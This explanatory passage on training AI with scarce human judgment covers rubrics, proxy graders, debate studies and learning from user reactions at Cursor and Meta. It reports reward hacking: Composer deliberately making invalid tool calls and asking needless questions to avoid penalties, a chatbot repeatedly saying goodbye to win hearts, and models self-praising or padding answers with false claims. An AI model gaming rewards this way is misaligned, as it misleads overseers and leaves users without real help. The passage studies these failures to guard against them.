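Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual people managed 75.1%. The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They then gave people the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. People's majority votes were right on 71.3% of these, compared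 with 60.5% for the AI rater. Using people's votes on these sentences and the AI rater's judgments on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

In a second round, the researchers gave people different parts of the AI rater's output for these difficult sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI rater's reasoning and verdict removed that benefit. People did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. With evidence alone, they did better when the AI rater was right and no worse when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the researchers combined the AI rater's confident judgments with votes from several people who had seen the evidence.

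By a third round, the pool of raters had more practice, and those working alone judged 82.7% of the sentences correctly. Evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI rater's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether their tools still help raters.

### Hearing both sides

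People may rely less on a model's wrong answers if they also see the case against them, but they may also benefit less from its correct ones. In an earlier study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a model that was right about three-quarters of the time. Those who first read its arguments for both options did better on questions it had got wrong, but not significantly better overall. When Jain and colleagues showed two opposing arguments, people stopped relying too much on wrong verdicts but also stopped benefiting from correct ones.

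Longer debates have given more encouraging results. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in five experiments on little-known topics in science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They chose topics and participants so that about half the participants began with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements in three short turns each. After reading a debate, participants chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

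The debates helped, but participants still did only a little better than a coin toss. More than half of the 16-point gain could have come from people abandoning false beliefs and guessing. The single-adviser group also started with higher accuracy, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. Groups that used weighted voting did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. This is still a weak basis for training a model, which would receive the wrong reward about a third of the time.

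Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and most of the weaker models gained little or nothing.

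## Stretching scarce expert judgment with rubrics and grader models

A neurologist would notice the unapproved doses that generalists miss. But reinforcement learning can take 100,000 judgments or more, and no neurologist has time to read that many migraine reviews. So developers use experts' time to prepare a proxy grader, a model that grades outputs in the expert's place. Often the expert writes a rubric that gives points for each criterion, the proxy grader checks every output against it, and the total becomes the reward.

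### How a rubric becomes a reward

Suppose a neurologist writes this rubric for reviews of one migraine drug:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the dose used in each trial | +5 |
| Reports how many patients left each trial early | +4 |
| Explains which trials deserve less trust | +3 |
| Recommends a dose that no regulator has approved | −8 |

The proxy grader decides whether each criterion is true of a review, and a program computes the score:

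score = (points for all the criteria that are true of the review) / (total of the positive points)

One review states the doses and the dropout numbers but recommends an unapproved dose. It scores (5 + 4 − 8) / 12, about 8%. Another states the doses, explains which trials deserve less trust, and recommends only approved doses, so it scores 8 / 12, about 67%. If the neurologist had forgotten to include the penalty for unapproved doses, the first review would have scored 75%, and training would have favoured it over the second.

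Writing the rubric might take the neurologist an hour. If the developer returns to the question 100 times during training and the model makes 16 attempts each time, the proxy grader scores 1,600 reviews without taking more of the neurologist's time. A rubric general enough for any migraine drug could be used to score many thousands of reviews.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that instead awards the 8 points to reviews that avoid the unapproved dose, and divides by all 20 points. The two reviews then score 45% and 80%. A blank page scores 40%, but this does no harm in the simplest version of GRPO, because the extra points cancel when training subtracts the group's average.

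### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, the test on which physicians disagreed so often, in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for what a good next reply should contain or avoid, with an average of about 11 per conversation. Most criteria are specific to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 originally graded the replies.

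Researchers test a grader by comparing its judgments with those of physicians who looked at the same replies. They measure agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" judgments even if one is much rarer. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a test on 29,511 judgments about consensus criteria. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians, who scored 0.672 against each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports a smaller test of 52 cases, done as part of adapting HealthBench for Japan. Graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, and the physicians scored 0.728.

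So graders agree with physicians roughly as often as physicians agree with each other, but that doesn't make graders equally good judges. Two physicians might differ only on borderline replies, while a grader with the same agreement rate might miss obvious mistakes, which training would then reinforce.

Changing the grader also changes the scores. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria specific to one conversation and stricter on consensus criteria, so no single correction would make their scores comparable. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests Chinese medical models, found that for each of 11 models, GPT-5.1 accepted fewer criteria than a grader calibrated to physicians.

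### GDPval

OpenAI built another test, *GDPval*, from professionals' own work in 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The professionals needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. Candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set of 1,320. Each professional wrote a request based on real work, attached any files it needed, and supplied the finished document, spreadsheet or other product.

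Other professionals from the same occupation then compared this work with a model's attempt, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. That comes to 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly 2,000 hours of professional time. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

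OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to imitate these comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues counted two judgments as full agreement if they matched, half agreement if only one was a tie, and no agreement if they were opposite. On this scale, the grader agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, and professionals agreed with each other 70.8%. Random choices would agree about half the time, so the grader's margin over chance was roughly three-quarters of the professionals' margin.

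The grader agreed less with professionals when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. A developer that trains a model with a grader from the same family might therefore reward habits those models share. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, some because the grader couldn't use the internet or run programs in languages other than Python. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

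### Rubrics for other professions

Mahmoud and colleagues list newer sets, such as PRBench and ProfBench, which cover law, finance, science and consulting. OpenAI has released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on questions clinicians ask in their work. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the benchmark's scores are adjusted for length, because longer replies can otherwise score higher.

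Many occupations still have little test coverage. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that existing tests barely cover. Mercor calls the estimate provisional because it counted only 29 tests.

Splitting a broad judgment into small questions can make graders much more reliable. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared two automated ways of grading personal health assistants with the judgments of six experts. Grading against broad principles gave an agreement of 0.291 with the experts, where 1 is perfect. Using specific yes-or-no criteria instead raised it to 0.876.

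### Training on rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI tested whether rubrics also work as rewards. They had GPT-4o write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions, using reference answers as a guide. Each criterion was labelled essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using the small model GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

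The rubrics helped most when the grader read all the criteria and then gave one overall rating, instead of adding up the weights. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings without a rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse because it missed what each question required.

In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. This let them compare rubrics that physicians had written with rubrics from a model:

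| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The small difference between the last two rows suggests that an expert can write a good answer and leave the rubric to a model. On a task that no model can do, a person still has to write that answer. The results may somewhat overstate the benefit of rubrics, because HealthBench uses rubrics for grading and so resembles the training.

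A model can also use failed criteria to work out what to fix. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), the model revised its best attempts using the criteria they had failed. This method did better than other reinforcement learning methods across 14 tests.

### Updating the grader during training

These rubrics stay fixed while the model's outputs change during training, so a rubric that separates good stories from bad ones at the start may stop doing so once the model has learned to satisfy it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests whether an expert can keep correcting the grader with relatively few judgments.

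They used two tasks that have no answer key. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write 1,000-word stories from 500 training prompts. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for a proposed alignment project, with about 300 real proposals as training prompts. Each plan had to be detailed enough to carry out in about a week.

In a variation on sandwiching, a stronger model stood in for the human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans. For each story or plan, the expert model wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The proxy grader was a copy of the small model being trained.

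Ye and Benton first measured how much training could achieve if the expert model judged every output. This took roughly 100,000 judgments and raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. These gains are the full performance gap, so recovering 35% of it means gaining about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans.

As a simple baseline, Ye and Benton gave the proxy grader the expert's grading instructions and trained the model against its scores. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps while the proxy grader's kept rising. They used expert checks to stop training before the fall, when the model had recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans. Improving the model's instructions without training it recovered nothing for stories and 25% for plans.

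Their rubric method tried to delay this over-optimization and correct the grader when it happened:

1. The small model writes new outputs, and the expert model critiques and scores them.
2. A strong model reads 10 of these outputs, compares the expert's critiques with the proxy grader's, and writes a rubric to correct the differences. It repeats this to produce 20 candidate rubrics for stories, or 10 for plans.
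3. The researchers test the candidates on 800 to 960 outputs that the expert has scored, and combine the three that match the expert best.
4. The small model trains against the proxy grader for 50 steps.
5. The expert judges 100 new outputs. If its average score hasn't fallen significantly, training continues. Otherwise, the process starts again with fresh critiques.

For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert judgments, 50 times fewer than full expert supervision. Most of those judgments were used to choose rubrics and check for over-optimization. Later rubrics added little, even though they drew on critiques of the model's latest stories. For plans, rubrics recovered about 35% of the gap with 30 times fewer judgments, but they did no better than giving the proxy grader the expert's instructions.

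Fine-tuning the proxy grader worked much better than putting a rubric in its prompt. Ye and Benton trained the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and repeated the training at regular intervals with critiques of the latest outputs.

| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert judgments | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judges everything | 100% | About 150,000 | 100% | On the order of 100,000 |
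| Proxy grader with the expert's instructions | 8% | Only to decide when to stop | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Rubrics | Up to 35% | About 3,000 | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning with less data | About 80% | About 7,500 | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning with more data | 100% | About 50,000 | 100% | More than with less data |

The figures of 150,000, 7,500 and 50,000 follow from the ratios that Ye and Benton report. Fine-tuning needs a large first batch of judgments, at least 3,000 in these experiments. Fine-tuning on only a few lowered the story grader's agreement with the expert.

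The later updates to the grader also mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted story training from the beginning, they could recover the full gap only with graders that had learned from later stories as well as the original model's.

### Why written feedback helped

The proxy grader learned much more from the expert's critiques than from the scores. Ye and Benton trained one story grader to predict only the score, using as many expert judgments as their largest fine-tuning run. The model learned to exploit this grader within 200 training steps of every update. In another test, a grader trained on only the critiques did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores.

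A likely reason is that a score fits many explanations. Suppose an expert gives a story 40 because its ending contradicts its beginning. A grader that sees only the 40 may learn to mark stories down for being short or containing a lot of dialogue. The small model can then raise its score by writing longer stories with less dialogue, without fixing the plot. A critique that mentions the ending points the grader to the actual fault, which may also appear in later stories that look quite different.

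However, the graders differed in more than their feedback. The score-only grader produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, which may itself have made them harder to exploit.

Ye and Benton also tried to save judgments by asking the expert about the outputs on which the grader was least certain or most mistaken, but this worked no better than choosing at random. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also looked for a reward model's weak spots, but on a much larger scale. People carefully checked a small set of preference labels. Language models then used these labels as examples to label pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong. After eight rounds, the researchers scaled up without further human labels and ended with 26 million preference pairs. The resulting reward models did better than earlier open ones on seven tests.

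No person judged the stories or plans in Ye and Benton's experiments, which is the main weakness of their evidence. The expert model that supplied the feedback also judged whether the results had improved, so the experiments show that a small model can learn a larger model's preferences. Human experts may be less consistent, get tired, or write much shorter feedback than Opus did. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

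### What the judgments would cost

Suppose a human expert charges $100 an hour and takes half an hour per judgment, so each judgment costs $50. Judging 150,000 stories would cost $7.5 million and take 75,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work. The 3,000 judgments for the rubric method would cost $150,000, but the method recovered only about 35% of the gap.

For stories, fine-tuning with less data looks like much better value. Its 7,500 judgments would cost $375,000 and recover about 80% of the gap, so an extra $225,000 buys about 45 percentage points. Recovering the last 20 points takes 50,000 judgments and $2.5 million, or more than $100,000 per additional point.

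Real prices could be much higher, because GDPval's comparisons took over an hour each and a written critique takes longer than a score. But if the developer trained a second model on the same task, it could start with the existing grader and would not need to pay for every judgment again.

### What rubrics leave out

Models can exploit a rubric by producing outputs that the grader wrongly accepts, or by satisfying every criterion while getting worse at something the rubric doesn't mention.

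Mahmoud and colleagues, who also work at Scale AI, measured both problems by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and counted how many of them all three checkers rejected.

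With the weak grader on medical questions, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions:

- They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving a dose when the criterion asked for the dose and the number of patients.
- They gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated.
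- They accepted an answer on the right general topic that missed the specific point.

Graders can also be biased toward features unrelated to the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies such biases by adding 0.5 to the reward when an answer has a particular feature, such as praise for itself. A small model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. When self-praise earned the bonus, the model learned to praise its own answers and its HealthBench score fell to 36.1. Models learned to earn the bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers.

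A better grader doesn't help with what the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare answers from before and after training with the strong grader. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised ratings for completeness by about 1 point but lowered them for conciseness by 2.9, relevance by 1.1 and factual correctness by 0.85.

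The weights in these model-written rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning. Only about 9% rewarded accuracy that the grader had to check, or the absence of something undesirable. A model can therefore gain points by adding more facts and warnings, and lose little if some are wrong or irrelevant. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more false claims. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are better balanced, but still give about 76% of their weight to things an answer should include.

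Listing what a migraine review should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scores reflect such errors by planting single errors in otherwise unchanged medical answers. Clinicians reviewed a sample of these errors and judged about 80% serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third test, the most common result was no change in score.

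HealthBench's rubrics ranked the original answer above the damaged one 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question, did little better than guessing. The rubrics often caught errors their writers had anticipated, such as telling someone with an emergency to wait. They were much worse at catching wrong doses, although the clinicians who reviewed the wrong doses all agreed that these errors mattered.

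A general criterion such as "contains no factual errors" is a weak substitute for a specific one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. Where a rubric included the general criterion, 93% of the summaries passed it. But where physicians had named specific false or harmful claims to avoid, 22% of the summaries made at least one of them. Among those that had passed the general check, the figure was 28%.

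### Finding the errors during training

Developers can add criteria for known types of error. When Farrow and colleagues did this, the grader caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of wrong treatments. It also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after the grader's training data ended.

They also tried having a model search the web for evidence on each claim in an answer. This caught about 78% of the planted errors that hadn't changed the rubric score. But it objected to something in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those objections were right. A developer that subtracted points for every objection might therefore teach its model to leave out true claims that are hard to find online.

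Other checks can show when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading outputs every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger one from another model family, to see whether the training grader has begun to overrate them. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second grader. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. With a weak grader, this likelihood stopped rising at about the same time as true progress on the rubric stopped, while the training score kept climbing.

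Both checks use the same rubric, so neither can reveal a fault that the rubric omits. Finding one requires someone to read the model's current outputs without the rubric. A neurologist who did this might notice that the migraine reviews had become twice as long and now included irrelevant warnings, and add a criterion that subtracts points for padding. At $50 per judgment, it would cost $5,000 to have the neurologist read 100 reviews, as many as Ye and Benton's expert model judged at each check.

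## Turning users' reactions into training signals

A neurologist who asks a model for a migraine review to use in a talk will read the result anyway, so the developer doesn't have to pay an expert to read it. But the developer has to infer the neurologist's opinion from what they click, type, change or keep.

### What each reaction reveals

| Reaction | What it can reveal | When it arrives | What else could explain it |
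|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart | Whether the user liked the response as a whole | Within seconds or minutes | A friendly tone, or the user's mood |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer the user preferred | As soon as the user has looked at both | Length or layout, or a quick click to get back to work |
| Correction | What was wrong, and often what should replace it | Minutes to days | A change of plan, or personal style |
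| Follow-up complaint | What went wrong, in the user's words | In the next message | An unclear request |
| Output kept or deleted | Whether the output was good enough to use | Seconds to months | Nobody checked it, or the project ended |

Suppose the review gives a dose as 100 mg and the neurologist changes it to 50 mg. The developer can use the edited review as a demonstration and also record a preference for it over the original. A thumbs-down or a bare score would reveal much less, because either could have many explanations. Even the edit is ambiguous. If the talk is about elderly patients who need a lower dose, the original figure may have been right for everyone else.

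Users rarely click rating buttons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages. Written reactions are much more common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of these messages, users asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. The first figure includes messages that only added a detail the user had left out, so it overstates how often ChatGPT was at fault. When a conversation stops, the user may have got what they needed or given up.

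Programming leaves clearer evidence, because an editor can record whether code stays in a project. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures they use at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. The Keep Rate is the share of an agent's changes that remain after a fixed time. If an agent writes 200 lines and the programmer removes or rewrites 50 of them within a day, the one-day Keep Rate is 75%. Cursor also has a language model read the programmer's next message. A request for the next feature suggests that the code worked, while a pasted stack trace (the report a program prints when it crashes) suggests that it didn't.

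People sometimes keep code that later causes trouble. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 code changes by Claude Code. It was still unclear whether projects that accept so much of an agent's code keep their quality over months. A developer could wait months for a better answer, but by then many other edits might have caused any fault.

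### How Cursor Tab learns to stay silent

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of which suggestions people accepted.

Frequent bad suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could predict the next edit from the code on the screen. In 2022, GitHub's rival product, Copilot, used a small separate model to score each situation and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions.

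In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, an ignored one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward for showing it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | Show nothing |
| 20% | −0.05 | Show nothing |
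| 25% | 0 | Either |
| 40% | +0.15 | Show it |
| 80% | +0.55 | Show it |

A model that maximises this reward will show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor can change the threshold by changing the rewards. Rewards of 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection, for example, would raise it to 40%. Cursor's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size, because otherwise a closing bracket would earn as much as a ten-line function.

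Nobody tells the model each suggestion's chance of acceptance. Training uses a policy gradient, a common type of reinforcement learning. In its standard form, it changes the model's weights in this direction:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here θ is the model's weights and J(θ) is its average reward. The state s is the programmer's code, the action a is a particular suggestion or none, and R(s, a) is the reward. π(a | s) is the probability that the model chooses action a in state s. ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest, and E is an average over the actions the model takes. Training adjusts the weights to make accepted suggestions more likely and ignored ones less likely.

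Cursor needs on-policy data because the average has to cover the current model's own actions. Suppose programmers ignored most of an old version's suggestions to rename variables, and an update made those suggestions rare. The old records would still contain thousands of ignored renaming suggestions but little about the suggestions the new version makes instead. Cursor therefore releases the new version and collects users' reactions to it. In 2025, each round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

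When Tab shows nothing, Cursor also can't find out whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. Policy gradient methods partly avoid this problem by letting the model choose at random some of the time, so it occasionally shows a suggestion it would usually withhold.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300 of them (30%), the new model would make 790 in the same situations and programmers would accept about 303 (38.4%). They would get almost the same amount of useful help while ignoring 487 suggestions instead of 700, so the benefit came mainly from fewer interruptions.

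### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is the model behind Cursor's coding agent, which edits files, runs commands and exchanges messages with the programmer. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out, it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. In March 2026, they described a way to train Composer on real users' reactions:

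1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer.
2. Its software converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version Cursor is training. Data from older versions would make progress harder and increase the risk of over-optimization.

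Each round also needs a lot of data, because individual reactions are noisy. A programmer may delete a good edit because a manager has cancelled the feature. If programmers usually keep 80% of edits, the share they keep in a sample of 100 will typically vary by about 4 percentage points by chance. In a sample of 100,000, it will vary by about 0.13 points, which is small enough to make a 2-point improvement clear.

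Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving different versions to different users at the same time. With the improved version, edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest. If 10% of users had sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, and the change is relative, about 9.7% would do so with the improved version. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or margins of error. The improved version also responded 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in complaints.

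During this training, Composer learned two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the low reward for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

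The second exploit was asking unnecessary questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the programmer to clarify the request. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never discouraged Composer from asking too often, and its rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not changed the reward. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and adjusted the reward to stabilise the rate of editing.

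Tab's reward was designed to create a similar incentive. A reward of 0 for making no suggestion is reasonable because the programmer loses nothing when Tab stays out of the way. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets a needless question instead still has the bug after answering it.

### Can a model get away with exploits on real users?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but argue that real users make exploits easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that exploits its reward just gets a higher score, whereas a programmer who needs working code will notice that the job isn't done, which alerts the developer to a fault in the reward. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

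This last point holds only if the reward is right, and an exploit shows that it isn't. Cursor's examples only partly support the claim. Programmers presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so any dislike had no effect on training. The needless questions didn't lower the reward either, and Cursor found them by tracking how often Composer edited code. Real users can expose an exploit only if the developer records how it harms them and monitors something besides the reward.

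Users sometimes even reward the exploit. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million responses from Meta's chatbot, 100,000 of which had received a heart. It learned to predict the probability of a heart from the response and up to ten turns of conversation. Its forecasts were good. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts.

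They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same weights for helpfulness and safety scores, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
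| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said it turn after turn, even when the user hadn't finished. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Although real users were present throughout, ranking the versions by hearts alone would have put the worst-affected one first. The researchers found the problem by reading responses.

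The 28% increase also amounted to only about 280 extra hearts per million responses. To get them, Han and colleagues accepted a large drop in helpfulness, as judged by a reward model trained on hired annotators' preferences. The heart-based reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, so it would be little help in catching an unapproved migraine dose.

Cursor's claim is more plausible for code, where an exploit often leaves the programmer with something that doesn't run. It is much weaker for mistakes users overlook or flattery they enjoy.

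### Learning from what users write

A complaint such as "you left out the dropout rates" contains more information than the absence of a heart reaction, but the developer still has to turn it into training data. Jin and colleagues, who also worked at Meta, had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the unsatisfactory reply using the user's feedback, then recorded a preference for the rewrite over the original. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples.

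They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without training a separate reward model on them. For each pair, the penalty is:

−log σ(β × [log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability it gave that reply before training. The formula has the same form as the penalty for fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model, but a reply's score is now β times the log of π/π₀. At the start, this ratio is 1 for both replies and the penalty is about 0.69. The penalty falls as the rewrite becomes more probable relative to the reply that drew the complaint. Jin and colleagues also included a short description of each user's preferences, which a model had written from the user's past conversations, because a neurologist and a patient can ask the same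 question about migraine and want very different answers.

For the evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model compared new replies with ChatGPT's original ones, using later conversations from 100 users. It judged how each user would rate the two replies:

| Training | Share of comparisons won against ChatGPT's replies |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original Llama model | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the reply or the feedback | 46.3% |
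| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% |

The feedback helped, but training without it still produced about 70% of the gain, so most of the benefit may have come from using real users' requests and keeping only good replies. In a small study, ten people preferred the feedback-trained model's replies to the original Llama model's 72.6% of the time.

Jin and colleagues didn't want to train Llama on ChatGPT's writing, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new replies to fit around them. Llama therefore learned from complaints about different text, which also makes it hard to tell how much the complaints could have contributed. A developer that trained on conversations with its own current model would avoid this mismatch, and Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from doing so continuously.

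Many requests receive no feedback. For each of these, the researchers generated 64 replies, had a reward model score them in light of the user's description, and then trained the model on the best and worst replies as a pair. This model won 61.0% of comparisons on how well replies suited the individual user, against 52.7% for a similar model trained without the descriptions. Training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten.

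No public collection of real users' feedback on complex reasoning existed, so Jin and colleagues simulated it for mathematics. They started with 10,000 wrong solutions in which people had already marked the faulty steps. A simulated user then made comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without giving the right answer. After training, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This suggests that pointing out a mistake can be enough to improve a model, even if the supervisor can't fix the mistake. But real users would have to find the mistakes themselves, without the careful marking that the simulated user relied on.

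*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) also used simulated users, with an agent that received one piece of feedback per task. The agent's score rose from 21.3 to 34.55 after 500 pieces of feedback. In a shorter experiment with 320 tasks, numerical ratings alone added little. An agent that received only these ratings scored 29.1, compared with 28.2 for a version whose rubrics came from the task alone.

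*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) supplements scarce user ratings with predicted ones. The researchers collected satisfaction ratings from people who used coding agents, then trained a model to predict the ratings other users would have given. Combining the two let them compare agent designs with fewer responses from people. They used the ratings to evaluate agents, but a developer could also train on the predicted ratings, with the same risk of over-optimization as with any reward model.

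Composer's users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects agents to work alone for several hours at a time, after which the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. These longer tasks will produce fewer judgments, though each should be clearer. But if the user rejects six hours of work, the developer still has to work out which step went wrong.

Companies can also train a model on user data without turning the data into a reward. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor and SpaceXAI trained that model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how programmers work with agents. For reinforcement learning on difficult problems, they used environments that AI agents built around each problem. Engineers specified the problem and how to verify a solution.

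### Whose work developers may train on

An expert's correction can't improve a model if the developer isn't allowed to use it. The default rules at OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor depend largely on who pays for the account:

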